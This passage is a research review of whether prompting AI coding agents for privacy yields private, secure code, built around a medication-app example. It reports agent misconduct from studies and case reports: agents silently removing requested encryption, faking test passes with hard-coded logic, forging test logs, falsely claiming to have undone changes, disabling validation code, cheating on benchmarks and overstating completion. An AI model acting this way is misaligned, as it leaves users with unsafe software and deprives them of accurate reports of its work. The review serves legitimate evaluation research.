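Newer models are often better at recognising secure code. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of functions from before and after a security fix and asked them to choose one, without mentioning security. On C and C++ code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the fixed version 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 81% of the time. Some recent models did much worse, and Mistral Large 2512 did no better than chance. Choosing between two finished functions is also easier than keeping the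 signing key out of the code when writing a login page.

In Khan's experiment, the model that wrote the most reliable code also wrote the least secure code. All 25 of DeepSeek V3.2's programs started without changes, but they contained 63 of the 107 faults found by static analysis. Three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs wouldn't start, but its code had only 21 faults. DeepSeek's programs were longer and often included unrequested features, such as administrative lists and transaction histories, which meant more code that could contain faults and more data to protect.

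## Does asking for privacy in the prompt work?

Asking for privacy seems to work when the prompt spells out what the code must do, but there is little evidence that a short request makes much difference. In the most direct test, 31 specific guidelines removed every risky practice that a detector could find in generated Android apps. Nobody seems to have run the same test with "keep it private" or "comply with the GDPR", so most of the evidence on short requests comes from studies of security, readability and speed.

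### Five ways to ask

Suppose every prompt for the medication app begins with the same two sentences: "Build an app in which patients log their medication and share weekly summaries with a carer. An administrator runs it." The table shows requests the prompt's writer could add, from least to most specific.

| Kind of request | What the prompt adds | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
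| No mention | Nothing | Privacy and security |
| General wish | "Keep patients' data private and comply with the GDPR." | Security, readability, speed and error handling, but not privacy |
| Named protection | "Encrypt the notes, and use row-level security." | Security, plus one case study of encrypted messaging |
| Detailed rules | "Registration asks for a name, an email address and a password, and nothing else. A carer can read the weekly summary of a patient who invited them, but not the log or the notes. The administrator can't read any of these. Delete log entries after 12 months. Never write notes to the server's logs." | Privacy, in Android apps and in written descriptions of apps |
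| A rule with a test | "Patients can read only their own notes. Write a test that saves a note as Ana and then requests it from the database as Ben. It passes only if Ben gets nothing and Ana can still open the note." | Speed, robustness and similar qualities, but not privacy or security |

A general request for privacy in a medication app leaves almost every decision to the generator, including whether a carer may read the notes and how long to keep the log. Mentioning the GDPR doesn't settle these questions, because the regulation doesn't list what a medication app needs.

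Naming a protection leaves less for the generator to decide, but the generator could still satisfy "use row-level security" with the always-true rule that lets anyone read `dose_log`. The detailed rules exclude that option. The nurse could write most of them without knowing any programming, since they mostly specify who should see what, but would probably not think to cover the server's logs.

### A general reminder about security

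*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from security mistakes that human programmers made and later fixed. Each of its 186 tasks starts with an open-source project as it stood just before the fix, with the flawed feature deleted. A coding agent must write the feature again from a description. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the original flaw.

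The study tested 12 combinations of agent and model. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, produced the most working code when paired with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks, but they both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five working solutions were insecure. No combination produced solutions that both worked and passed the security tests on more than 12.9% of the tasks.

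The task descriptions don't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues gave every agent a standing instruction to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The agent that scored 11.8% therefore had a general request for security in its prompt. They report no run without the instruction, so it may have helped, but it left most of the flaws in place.

In one of the failures, the agent had to write code for login sessions that expire after a set time. Its code stored the time limit but never compared it with the session's age. If the medication app had this fault, someone who copied a carer's session from a shared computer could still read the patient's summaries months later. The feature would pass an ordinary test because a new session works as it should.

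SusVibes is a hard test because people got each of these features wrong on the first attempt. It also covers privacy only partly. Its 79 types of weakness include storing sensitive data unencrypted and writing it to logs. They don't include collecting more data than the software needs or keeping it for too long.

An agent that adds to an existing project may copy its flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) compared agents working near secure and insecure code. When agents wrote a new server application beside insecure ones, the share of correct and secure results fell by 3.4% on average. On 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects, the average gap was 35.4%. Agents prompted to be careful about security copied fewer flaws but still copied some. So if the first version of the medication app has an always-true rule on `dose_log`, an agent that later adds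 a table of blood pressure readings might give it the same rule, even if the new prompt tells it to be careful about security.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes, with 200 tasks from 108 projects. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 pairings of agent and model up to June 2026. The best scored 24.0% for code that worked and was secure. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just behind it.

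The last column of this table is the difference between the two before it.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

About 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions were secure, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. But Fable 5.1 also completes many more tasks, so it produced working but insecure code slightly more often than the older model did. Someone who accepts any code that works would therefore be no safer using Fable 5.1 on these tasks.

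*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a similar result from a July study of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, but only 24% to 36% worked and avoided the flaw each task was designed to test. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but said it had no influence over the tests or the conclusions.

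The newer SusVibes scores also have problems. The tasks come from public fixes, which a model may have seen in training. When Endor Labs tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, it confirmed 30 cases of cheating with one agent and 38 with another. The signs included long comments that matched the original project's word for word. Endor Labs also sells a security tool for coding agents, so it has an interest in low scores.

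In the same test, Fable 5 scored 29% for working, secure code in Cursor but 19.0% in Claude Code. Changing the agent software might therefore help more than adding a sentence about security to the prompt. Endor Labs lists prompt changes among its measures against cheating, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the general reminder that Zhao and colleagues used.

### The same wish in other words

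People word the same request differently, and this can change the code they get. Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RobuNFR* with requests for good design, readability, reliability and speed. They had ChatGPT write ten versions of each request and added them to short Python tasks for four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. When the prompt didn't mention speed, the model wrote a loop over every such number, and the program took too long and failed. It wrote a fast but wrong formula when told to "Optimize for performance", and a fast and correct one when told to "Keep performance in mind".

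Asking improved the qualities that Lin and colleagues measured, reducing code smells by 35% on average and readability problems by 24%. But the share of tasks with correct code usually fell, and it varied more with the prompt's wording. Its standard deviation across wordings was 0.48 points when the prompt asked only for working code and 2.48 points when it also asked for one of these qualities.

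Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest drop, 39%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks in one set when prompted only for working code, and 32.0% when also prompted for reliable error handling. GPT-4o never lost more than about 6%, so a current model might lose less than 39%. Many of the requests for error handling were for "multiple" or "various" techniques, which is odd for a function a few lines long and probably makes it more likely to break.

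Lin and colleagues also compared asking at the start with asking for improvements to finished code. Asking at the start generally produced more correct programs, while asking afterwards improved design and readability more. They didn't test privacy or security in either case. For the medication app, it makes practical sense to ask at the start, because removing the blood type field after patients have registered also means dealing with the blood types already in the database.

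### Naming the flaw to avoid

Zhao and colleagues gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet two more specific prompts, both of which kept the general reminder. One required the agent to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a catalogue before writing any code. The other included the exact catalogue entry for the flaw the task tested, which is more help than a user could normally provide.

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
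|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the exact weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the exact weakness raised the number of secure, working solutions from 22 to 28 out of 186. With so few tasks, part of that increase could be chance. Letting the agent choose the weaknesses itself did about as well, but reduced the number of working solutions by 13. The agent picked around seven weaknesses per task, though there was usually only one to find, and often missed it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at avoiding risks but sometimes focused so much on security that it overlooked what the feature had to do.

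These results count against the idea that a generator writes insecure code only because nobody has mentioned the danger. A better description of the danger might still help. The prompt told the agent to pay attention to certain catalogue entries, which describe general types of mistake rather than what the code in front of the agent should do. A programmer could directly follow a rule such as "A session older than the limit must not log anyone in", but SusVibes hasn't tested prompts that contain such rules.

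### Privacy International asks for encryption

*Bad Vibes*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports the results of a small test that included asking for a privacy protection by name. The group gave AI coding tools to an experienced developer, who built three pieces of software, and to a novice, who built a website for reviewing hiking trails.

Two of the developer's projects used Matrix, an open standard that lets different messaging services exchange messages. One was a server that the tool described as a "100% complete implementation". It kept much of its data in temporary memory and lost it at every restart, including the keys it used to prove its identity. Every copy of the server would also have presented the same keys.

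The other was a messaging app designed to look like the old MSN Messenger. The developer had to ask more than once for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

| What the developer did | What the tool produced |
|---|---|
| Asked for a messaging app | An app that sent every message unencrypted |
| Asked for end-to-end encryption | A home-made encryption scheme instead of the one in the Matrix standard |
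| Asked for the Matrix standard | Code based on Olm, a Matrix encryption library that has been obsolete since 2024 |
| Pointed out the problems | A version with the encryption removed, and no notice that it was gone |
| Kept asking | An unfinished attempt to use Vodozemac, the library that replaced Olm |

The first version didn't break the Matrix standard, which allows unencrypted messages. The home-made encryption scheme was more worrying, because by then the developer had asked for protection. Cryptographers generally advise against such schemes because nobody else has checked them for mistakes. Privacy International suspected that this one had errors but didn't test it. The scheme also made the app less useful, since Matrix is meant to connect different apps and only people with the same app could decrypt the messages.

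Removing the encryption was the most serious failure. The app went on sending and receiving messages, so a user would have had no way to tell from the screen that anyone with access to the server could now read them. The tool also described its work inaccurately to the developer. The only encrypted messages the tool ever managed to send used its own scheme.

The developer's third project was a health app very similar to the medication app in this report. Users could log medicines, doses, blood pressure, weight and anxiety scores, and share summaries with carers. The main functions worked, including registration and login, and administrators could choose to use an extra login check. But the app stored passwords without a salt.

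Administrators could also see aggregated user data by default. Aggregates reveal less than individual logs, but the difference may be small in a small clinic. If only two patients have recorded anxiety scores, anyone who knows the average and one score can calculate the other.

Privacy International doesn't report that the health app's developer asked for salted passwords or for limits on the administrators, both of which the generator left out. A better prompt might therefore have fixed that app. In the messaging app, by contrast, the generator failed to provide something the developer had explicitly requested.

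The novice, by contrast, got explanations that were vague or full of jargon, and the tool tended not to acknowledge mistakes even when asked directly. Asking it "Is my data encrypted?" is therefore a poor substitute for checking, at least for someone who can't read the code.

These four case studies can't show how often such failures happen. Privacy International doesn't say which tool built which project, and it didn't repeat the requests or have anyone build the same software without AI. End-to-end encryption is also difficult for human programmers. A request for something simpler, such as salted passwords, might well have succeeded at once, as it did in most of the password tests described earlier. But the messaging case shows that a tool can receive a clear request, appear to fulfil it and later undo the work. Someone who asks for encryption should therefore check for it again after every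 change.

### Spelling out the rules

The Android guidelines are the best evidence that detailed instructions can work, though only for the practices they listed. *From Legal Text to Tech Specs* is a reason for caution about another kind of detail, the text of a law. The paper gave GPT-4o a California rule about people who have told a business not to sell or share their data. To opt back in, they must first ask and then separately confirm the choice.

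In this study, GPT-4o worked on 30 written descriptions of app features and didn't write or change any running software. Each description listed the user's steps and the conditions before and after them. GPT-4o first had to decide which descriptions needed changing to satisfy the rule. It was right 53.3% of the time when it answered only yes or no, little better than a coin toss, and 66.7% of the time when asked to reason step by step.

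Even with reasoning, GPT-4o missed many problems. It marked 12 descriptions for changes, and a legal expert agreed with eight. Given the 66.7% accuracy, it must also have missed six of the 14 descriptions that needed changes. It then rewrote the 12 it had marked. Eight of the new versions didn't violate the rule, but only two of those eight were also consistent with the rest of their description. In one case, GPT-4o added opt-in steps for a user who, according to the description, had already opted in.

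GPT-4o is an old model and 30 descriptions are a small sample, so these percentages are weak evidence about current tools. The study is still a useful warning against relying on the instruction "comply with the GDPR". GPT-4o was given the exact wording of one short rule, whereas a generator told only to comply with the GDPR has to find the relevant rules before applying them.

More detail in the prompt doesn't always add much. Pereira compared one-line requests for quality with longer specifications based on ISO/IEC 25010, using GPT-5.4 and 164 short Python tasks. The longer version listed constraints and success criteria, either as a paragraph or as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Here are the results for two of the four qualities tested. The readability column shows the number of style warnings, so lower is better.

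| Request in the prompt | Readability: warnings per ten lines | Error handling: tasks that passed the extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 83.4% |
| One line | 0.60 | 81.0% |
| Paragraph | 0.55 | 76.0% |
| JSON | 0.56 | 78.4% |

A one-line request produced nearly all of the improvement in readability. Pereira included the results without a request only for context and didn't test the difference between those and the one-line results statistically, but it is large. Longer specifications made the code slightly more readable and less sensitive to rewording. Writing them in prose or JSON made little difference.

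For error handling, the longer specifications did some harm. Pereira attributes this to extra checks that conflicted with the benchmark's tests. A function that rejects a strange input may be more reliable than one that tries to process it, yet fail a test that expects a particular answer. Detailed privacy rules could have a similar side effect. A generator that applies "the administrator can't read any of these" too broadly might also stop the administrator from closing an account.

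Pereira didn't test privacy, and notes that tasks this small can't assess security. The readability scores don't show that one line about privacy is enough. A function that counts digits can be more or less readable, but it holds no personal data, so a benchmark of such functions can't show whether a generator would leave out the blood type field.

### Adding a test to the rule

If a rule comes with a test, the generator can run the test and discover a failure before the user does. *ARCHCODE* (Han, Kim and Yoo, 2024), the closest published experiment, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each task description into a list of requirements, including ones the description didn't state. For a function that adds two whole numbers, an unstated requirement might be that it shouldn't accept text. Otherwise, given "1" and "2", it could join them and return "12".

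The model then wrote several versions of the code and, separately, tests for the requirements. The system ran the code against the tests and chose the versions that satisfied the most requirements, optionally giving some requirements more weight. This table shows how often the first answer met each standard on a benchmark of four non-functional qualities.

| Method | Speed | Robustness | Maintainability | Reliability | All four |
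|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 53.5% | 4.2% | 53.2% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Tests written straight from the description | 58.5% | 4.6% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 3.0% |
| Written requirements, each with tests | 62.9% | 40.9% | 56.4% | 68.5% | 25.2% |

Generating tests without first writing down the requirements barely increased the share of answers that met all four qualities, as one would expect if the tests had the same gaps as the description. Most of the gain from writing the requirements first was in robustness, where they specified which bad inputs to consider. Even then, three quarters of the answers failed on at least one quality. The model tested is much weaker than current ones.

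Han and colleagues didn't test privacy, but their method would suit many of the medication app's detailed rules. The two-account and clock tests described earlier would check who can read the notes and whether old entries disappear, and another test could check that registration asks for only three items. But a model that writes its own requirements could just as easily list a date of birth as something the app needs.

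The generator must also not be able to pass the test while leaving the faults in place. This happened when Privacy International's developer asked for tests of the Matrix server, and the tool added fixed values and special logic to make the program appear to pass. Han and colleagues had the model write the code and the tests separately so neither would influence the other. For the medication app, it would be safer still for someone else to write the test with Ana and Ben and keep it where the coding agent can't read or change it.

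## Why is a request for privacy not reliably honoured?

Researchers have proposed at least seven reasons why code generators don't reliably honour a request for privacy. Few of them have tested these reasons on privacy itself, so most of the evidence comes from studies of security or of how well agents follow instructions in general.

| Proposed cause | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| "Private" leaves the purpose, roles and retention period unstated | Direct for detailed instructions, borrowed from security for short ones |
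| Public code contains the same omissions | Direct, but only a correlation |
| Training and evaluation reward passing tests | Borrowed from security |
| A missing protection causes no visible error | Borrowed from security, and only plausible for collection and retention |
| Removing a restriction is a quick way to clear an error | Borrowed from security, plus one case of lost encryption |
| Instructions lose force over long sessions | Borrowed from general research on agents, with mixed results |
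| Agents misreport what they did | Borrowed from incident reports and one experiment, plus one privacy case |

### What the word "private" leaves open

A request for a "private" medication app leaves most decisions to the generator, so the app can meet the request and still include choices the nurse would reject. The Android study, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, provides the only direct support for this explanation. Across the four generators, the number of risky practices fell from 219 to zero when the prompts spelled out what to do.

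Security research suggests that a short request can achieve more than this explanation implies. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* recreated 70 situations in which an agent had introduced a fault. The researchers restored each project to its earlier state, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the fault came back. They ran each situation three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The standard condition used GPT-5.6 Terra and a short, non-expert prompt, and each other condition changed one thing.

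| Change to the standard condition | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent receives a general set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

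The phrase "ready for production" reduced the faults that came from an unstated security rule from 24.2% to 6.1%, even though it doesn't name any protection. The agent could evidently supply many of the missing rules itself. Privacy rules may be harder to supply. All production software should check its users' input, whatever it is for, but no general standard for such software settles whether Ana's carer may read her notes.

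The detailed prompts did worst. Their details were technical and did not reveal the security rule that the researchers were testing, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Android one. The researchers concluded from the agents' logs that agents followed these prompts more literally and used less judgement. A prompt that specifies every screen and table of the medication app but not who may read the notes could therefore produce a less private app than a vague prompt would.

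### Omissions in public code

Code generators learn from public code, so if most programmers leave out a protection, generators will tend to leave it out too. The Android results fit this explanation, since unrestricted backup was the most common fault in both popular apps and generated ones. But Android's defaults would produce that pattern whether a person or a model wrote the code. The popular apps are also only a stand-in for the models' training data, which the study did not examine.

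Rashidi found that models hashed passwords more securely than the human answers did, which simple copying can't explain. The models seem to have learned the standard advice about passwords as well as the bad examples. Programmers have probably written much less advice about backup rules or deleting old records, which might explain why models do worse there. Researchers could test this properly by training the same model twice, once on ordinary code and once on code with the omissions repaired.

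### What training rewards

Developers often train coding models by giving them programming tasks, testing the results and rewarding the attempts that pass. Suppose one task is to build the medication log, and no test logs in as Ben to request Ana's notes. The rule that is always true then earns the same reward as the correct one. The correct rule also carries more risk of losing the reward, because a small mistake in it could block Ana and fail the functional test.

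Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that models can get better at writing working code without getting better at writing secure code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code on 37.1% of the SusVibes tasks, about twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.3%. To compare security fairly, they looked only at tasks that all four models had solved. Averaged over three agents, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to those tasks were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The two models probably differ in many ways besides the rewards used in training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

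Changing the training is a better test of why models write insecure code. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to plan and test for security as well as write code. It improved results by 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes and 6.9 on BaxBench, and the gains extended to kinds of weakness that the training hadn't covered. The share of working solutions on SusVibes also rose by 13.6 points, so some of the security gain may reflect more programs working. Even so, the result suggests that models write insecure code partly because ordinary training does little to encourage secure code.

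Similar training for privacy would need tests that detect privacy faults, and current benchmarks contain few of these.

### Errors that nobody sees

Ordinary debugging tends to loosen access rules, because a rule that is too strict causes a visible error, while one that is too loose, like the always-true rule on `dose_log`, does not.

In the audit of 200 applications, one app's encryption failed invisibly. The app called an encryption function that doesn't exist in the library it was using, but the surrounding code caught the error and the app went on storing secrets without effective encryption. According to the audit, many invented functions break the program, so people find and correct them during development. The 13 faults of this kind that remained in the audited apps hadn't caused an obvious error.

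The same mechanism should apply to excessive data collection and missing deletion, which don't cause errors either. But no study has measured how much the mechanism contributes to privacy faults, so the explanation is only plausible for these two problems.

There is better evidence that agents remove restrictions to get rid of errors. Nine of the 70 recreated situations involved a repair that had weakened a security check. In the standard condition, the fault came back in 13 of 27 runs (48%), the highest rate for any of the seven kinds of cause tested. Asking for production-ready code reduced this to 7 of 27. These are small numbers, but the audit also traced faults to such repairs. In Privacy International's test, the messaging app also lost its encryption while the tool was responding to complaints about it.

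In 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault came back, the agent had explicitly identified the risk. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation but left the insecure code in place. In the medication app, this might be a comment above the always-true rule saying that it should be restricted before launch, which a nurse who never opens the file won't see.

### Complaints about ignored instructions

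Agents sometimes break clear instructions, so vague requests can't explain every failure. To study these and other failures, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports might describe harm during ordinary use, which left 789. The lead researcher and two annotators read these and confirmed 547 incidents. An incident could have more than one label, so the shares in this table overlap.

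| What the assistant did | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Lost track of the project's state or of earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
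| Gave an explanation that didn't match the code or its behaviour | 34 | 6.2% |
| Masked an error instead of fixing its cause | 13 | 2.4% |

In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The model then reported that it had undone the change, but it hadn't. In another incident, an assistant cleared an error by turning the failing validation code into comments, so it no longer ran.

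These percentages are shares of reported failures. They don't show how often assistants break instructions, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Users are more likely to report damage they can see. Al Hasan and Biswas rated almost 60% of the incidents as high or critical severity, and many involved crashed systems or deleted files. Users would rarely report a fault that let a carer read a patient's notes unnoticed, so the study probably undercounts privacy faults.

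Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of the incidents (44.6%) to assistants giving too little weight to the user's constraints while pursuing the main task. This nearly restates the problem, since the public reports rarely record the assistant's internal steps. They attribute another 122 (22.3%) to assistants pursuing a visible sign of success, such as a program that compiles. That fits the explanation about training rewards but doesn't prove it.

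### Standing rules and long sessions

Developers often put standing instructions in a file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files from 268 projects with the code that agents later wrote. For each instruction that could be checked in the code, they had a language model write a small program to check it, then ran the accepted programs on the agents' commits.

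Across the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, agents followed an instruction in an average of 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But few instructions were near this average, because agents followed 54.4% of them every time and never followed 37.3%.

The split suggests that agents consistently miss particular instructions rather than forgetting them at random. If so, repeating a failed instruction in the same words may not help. But a faulty checking program could produce the same split by returning the same wrong result on every commit, and Voria and colleagues found that only 67 of 94 sampled programs tested the instruction correctly. About a quarter of the instructions also had just one relevant commit. Only 18 instructions concerned security, with an average of 58.6%, and privacy wasn't a separate category.

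In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction that is very hard to misunderstand. The instruction, placed in a configuration file, was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. In 1,650 sessions, the agent never wrote this comment without the instruction. In the main tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it added the comment to 60–68% of functions. Lengthening the file, moving the instruction or adding a contradictory one made no detectable difference.

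The type of task mattered more. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when building a new analytics page, but in only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. This compares just two tasks, but it suggests that an agent may be more likely to break a privacy rule when someone later asks it to change a finished app.

Compliance also fell within sessions. On average, each additional function reduced the odds of compliance by about 5.6%:

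odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

If the agent started with a 75% chance of adding the comment, or odds of 3 to 1, its chance ten functions later would be about 63%. The real decline was less regular than the formula implies. Much of it happened in the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data, so it still has to be predicted in advance and then tested. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes such a test, run in October with four current agents, which could not confirm that rules faded. However, the tasks had only three steps, which may be too few for fading to appear.

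An agent can also lose a rule altogether when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, because the agent's software may replace the older parts with a summary that leaves out the rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this with seven models and nine tasks, each ending with a request that would break an earlier rule. Summarising the conversation reduced compliance by 62 percentage points for a rule against emailing outside addresses, 67 points for a rule against emails in languages other than English, and 43 points for a rule against emailing status reports. Compliance fell much less for safety norms already built into the models.

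If generated code follows the same pattern, an agent would probably still hash passwords after a summary, because that is standard practice. It would be more likely to drop a rule specific to the app, such as that carers must not see the notes. *Governance Decay* tested agents that send emails, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings.

Agents may also be more likely to break a rule if it is a prohibition. Three of the four models compared in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) followed prohibitions less reliably as conversations grew longer, but kept following positive requirements. Many privacy rules are prohibitions, such as "never write notes to the server's logs". A user could rewrite this one as "log only the time and the error code", though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps an agent keep following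 it.

A typical vibe-coded app is large enough that a model has many chances to stop following a rule while writing it. Among the 9,041 projects collected for the audit, the median project had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files.

### Reports that don't match the work

An agent's false report can stop the user from finding a privacy fault that is already in the software. Someone who can't read code has little evidence besides the app's screens and the agent's account of what it did.

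Dhuri measured how far an agent's account of its work could differ from the results. With a rules file, Codex CLI reported in 11 of its 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although the code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The agent had followed a line in the rules file and added a requirement that the hidden tests didn't allow for. Its own tests did pass, but they checked the code against its own reading of the task.

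The agent's statement about its tests was therefore accurate but misleading. The same could happen with the medication app if an agent tested the log with only Ana's account and reported that everything passed. The rate of 11 in 36 may not be typical, because all 11 steps came from four small projects in which later steps built on earlier ones.

The incidents with forged logs and invented repairs are more serious. Al Hasan and Biswas call one of their categories "deception", by which they mean what the assistant visibly did, not what it intended. Similarly, the tool used by Privacy International's developer described its encryption work inaccurately. No study has measured how often agents make false claims about privacy, such as saying that an app encrypts its notes when it doesn't.

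### Why guidelines worked and hints didn't

Two of the experiments on prompts seem to conflict. Detailed guidelines removed every flagged practice from the Android apps, but telling an agent the exact weakness to avoid helped only a little on SusVibes. The results may differ because the guidelines listed settings that an agent can get right in one place, while the security flaws depended on the whole program.

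Some of the evidence suggests that a privacy request is easier to honour when the change is local and the project is small. Nearly half of the practices flagged in the Android apps were unrestricted backup, which a developer can fix in the app's configuration. Choosing the columns for a query or removing a line that logs a password is also a local change. The Android generators wrote small apps from scratch, whereas the average SusVibes project already had about 236,000 lines of code in 1,186 files.

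But the repairs in SusVibes were usually small. The original programmers' security fixes averaged 30 lines in 1.6 files, so the agents didn't need to make changes throughout the program. Some of the Android guidelines, however, applied across the whole app. One called for a retention policy covering everywhere the app stores data, and another for clearing login details when a user logs out or deletes their account. The retention faults also fell to zero, although a clean-up function that missed some data might have satisfied the detector.

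A small repair can still depend on knowledge of the wider program. In one SusVibes task, taken from Django, a widely used framework for building websites, the agent had to write a function that checks a password. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, but the login took measurably longer if the username didn't exist. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames were real. The agent could have fixed this by running a dummy check inside the function, but only if it had considered how the rest of the login behaved.

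The difference in wording probably matters at least as much. The Android guidelines gave the generators specific instructions, such as to include only the required fields in a network request. The SusVibes hint named a general type of weakness, and the agent had to work out how it applied to the code. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list the likely weaknesses itself, its lists included 56% of the real ones even for solutions that turned out to be insecure, so the agent often failed to prevent a weakness it had already identified.

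The results may also conflict partly because of scoring, since only SusVibes required the code to work. The "one place" explanation is therefore partly right at best, and the existing results can't separate the effect of a requirement's location from the effects of its wording or scoring.

An experiment could separate them by giving one agent the same app and varying the location and the wording independently:

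| | A requirement the agent can meet in one place | A requirement that affects the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the danger | "Avoid insecure backups." | "Avoid exposing sensitive data." |
| Prompt states the behaviour | "Exclude login tokens from the phone's backup." | "A carer must never receive a patient's notes through any screen, email, export or log." |

The researchers would also need one group of prompts with no privacy instruction and another whose only privacy instruction is "keep patients' data private". Testers who hadn't seen the prompts should write the privacy tests. They should also write functional tests, so that an app couldn't pass by removing the backup or the carer's summary. Half of the runs should start from an empty project and half from a large existing one, to isolate the effect of the program's size.

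If the "one place" explanation is right, stating the behaviour should work for the backup but do little for the notes. If the wording matters more, stating the behaviour should work better than naming the danger in both columns. Each prompt would need many runs on many different apps. In the experiment with the 70 recreated faults, three identical runs gave different outcomes in 22% of cases.

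## Can reviewers, tools or safer defaults make up for the omissions?

Reviewers, tools and safer defaults can prevent some privacy faults in generated software, mostly in access control. They are much less likely to catch unnecessary data collection or missing deletion, because recognising those faults requires knowing what the app is for. Hardly anyone has measured how well these protections work on AI-generated apps.

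### What professional developers do

Professional developers who use AI assistants often don't trust them with privacy. Madampe and colleagues surveyed 51 people, recruited through an online platform, who had a median of nine years in the software industry. ChatGPT was the assistant they used most. This table shows how many gave each answer.

| Answer | Developers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| At first, expected the assistant's code to meet key privacy requirements | 33 |
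| Found that it sometimes met them without a specific request | 20 |
| Always put extra effort into checking the code for privacy | 27 |
| Mostly wrote privacy-related code by hand | 21 |
| Never used an assistant for privacy-related code | 22 |

The 22 in the last row probably include ten people who never used an AI assistant for anything.

In their written answers, 33 developers expressed distrust, 18 mentioned extra work, and 10 said the assistants failed to produce code that protected privacy. One reason was that an assistant may not understand the law or what a particular app needs. A developer with 20 years' experience had found discrepancies in generated code because privacy rules differ between Australian states and territories. Some participants gave the assistant made-up example data and adapted the resulting code themselves, while others relied on colleagues.

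Some of this distrust was about what happens to sensitive data that developers give the assistant, so not all 33 had found privacy faults in generated code. Madampe and colleagues also didn't inspect any code. Their survey shows that many developers check for privacy, but it doesn't show whether those checks work.

### How well developers recognise privacy problems

A developer who checks generated code can still miss a privacy problem. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, gave 30 developers a written description of a fitness app and asked them to identify its privacy issues and suggest remedies. The researchers worked with a former data protection lawyer to include ten issues, such as excessive data collection, a missing retention period, the sharing of location data and the reuse of data for advertising.

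Each developer first spent ten minutes working from their own knowledge. They then spent ten minutes with the web and ten with ChatGPT-4, in random order. They struggled with all three approaches. Their own knowledge was insufficient, and the web pages they found were often too complex. They preferred ChatGPT because its answers were clear and responded to their questions, although they generally mistrusted its accuracy. But many of those answers were generic and missed issues specific to the fitness app. For the medication app, an equivalent answer would be to encrypt health data, without addressing the carer's access to the notes.

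The developers had little time, and ChatGPT-4 is now an old model. But they had a description of what the app did with people's data, which someone reviewing a vibe-coded app may have to work out from thousands of lines of code.

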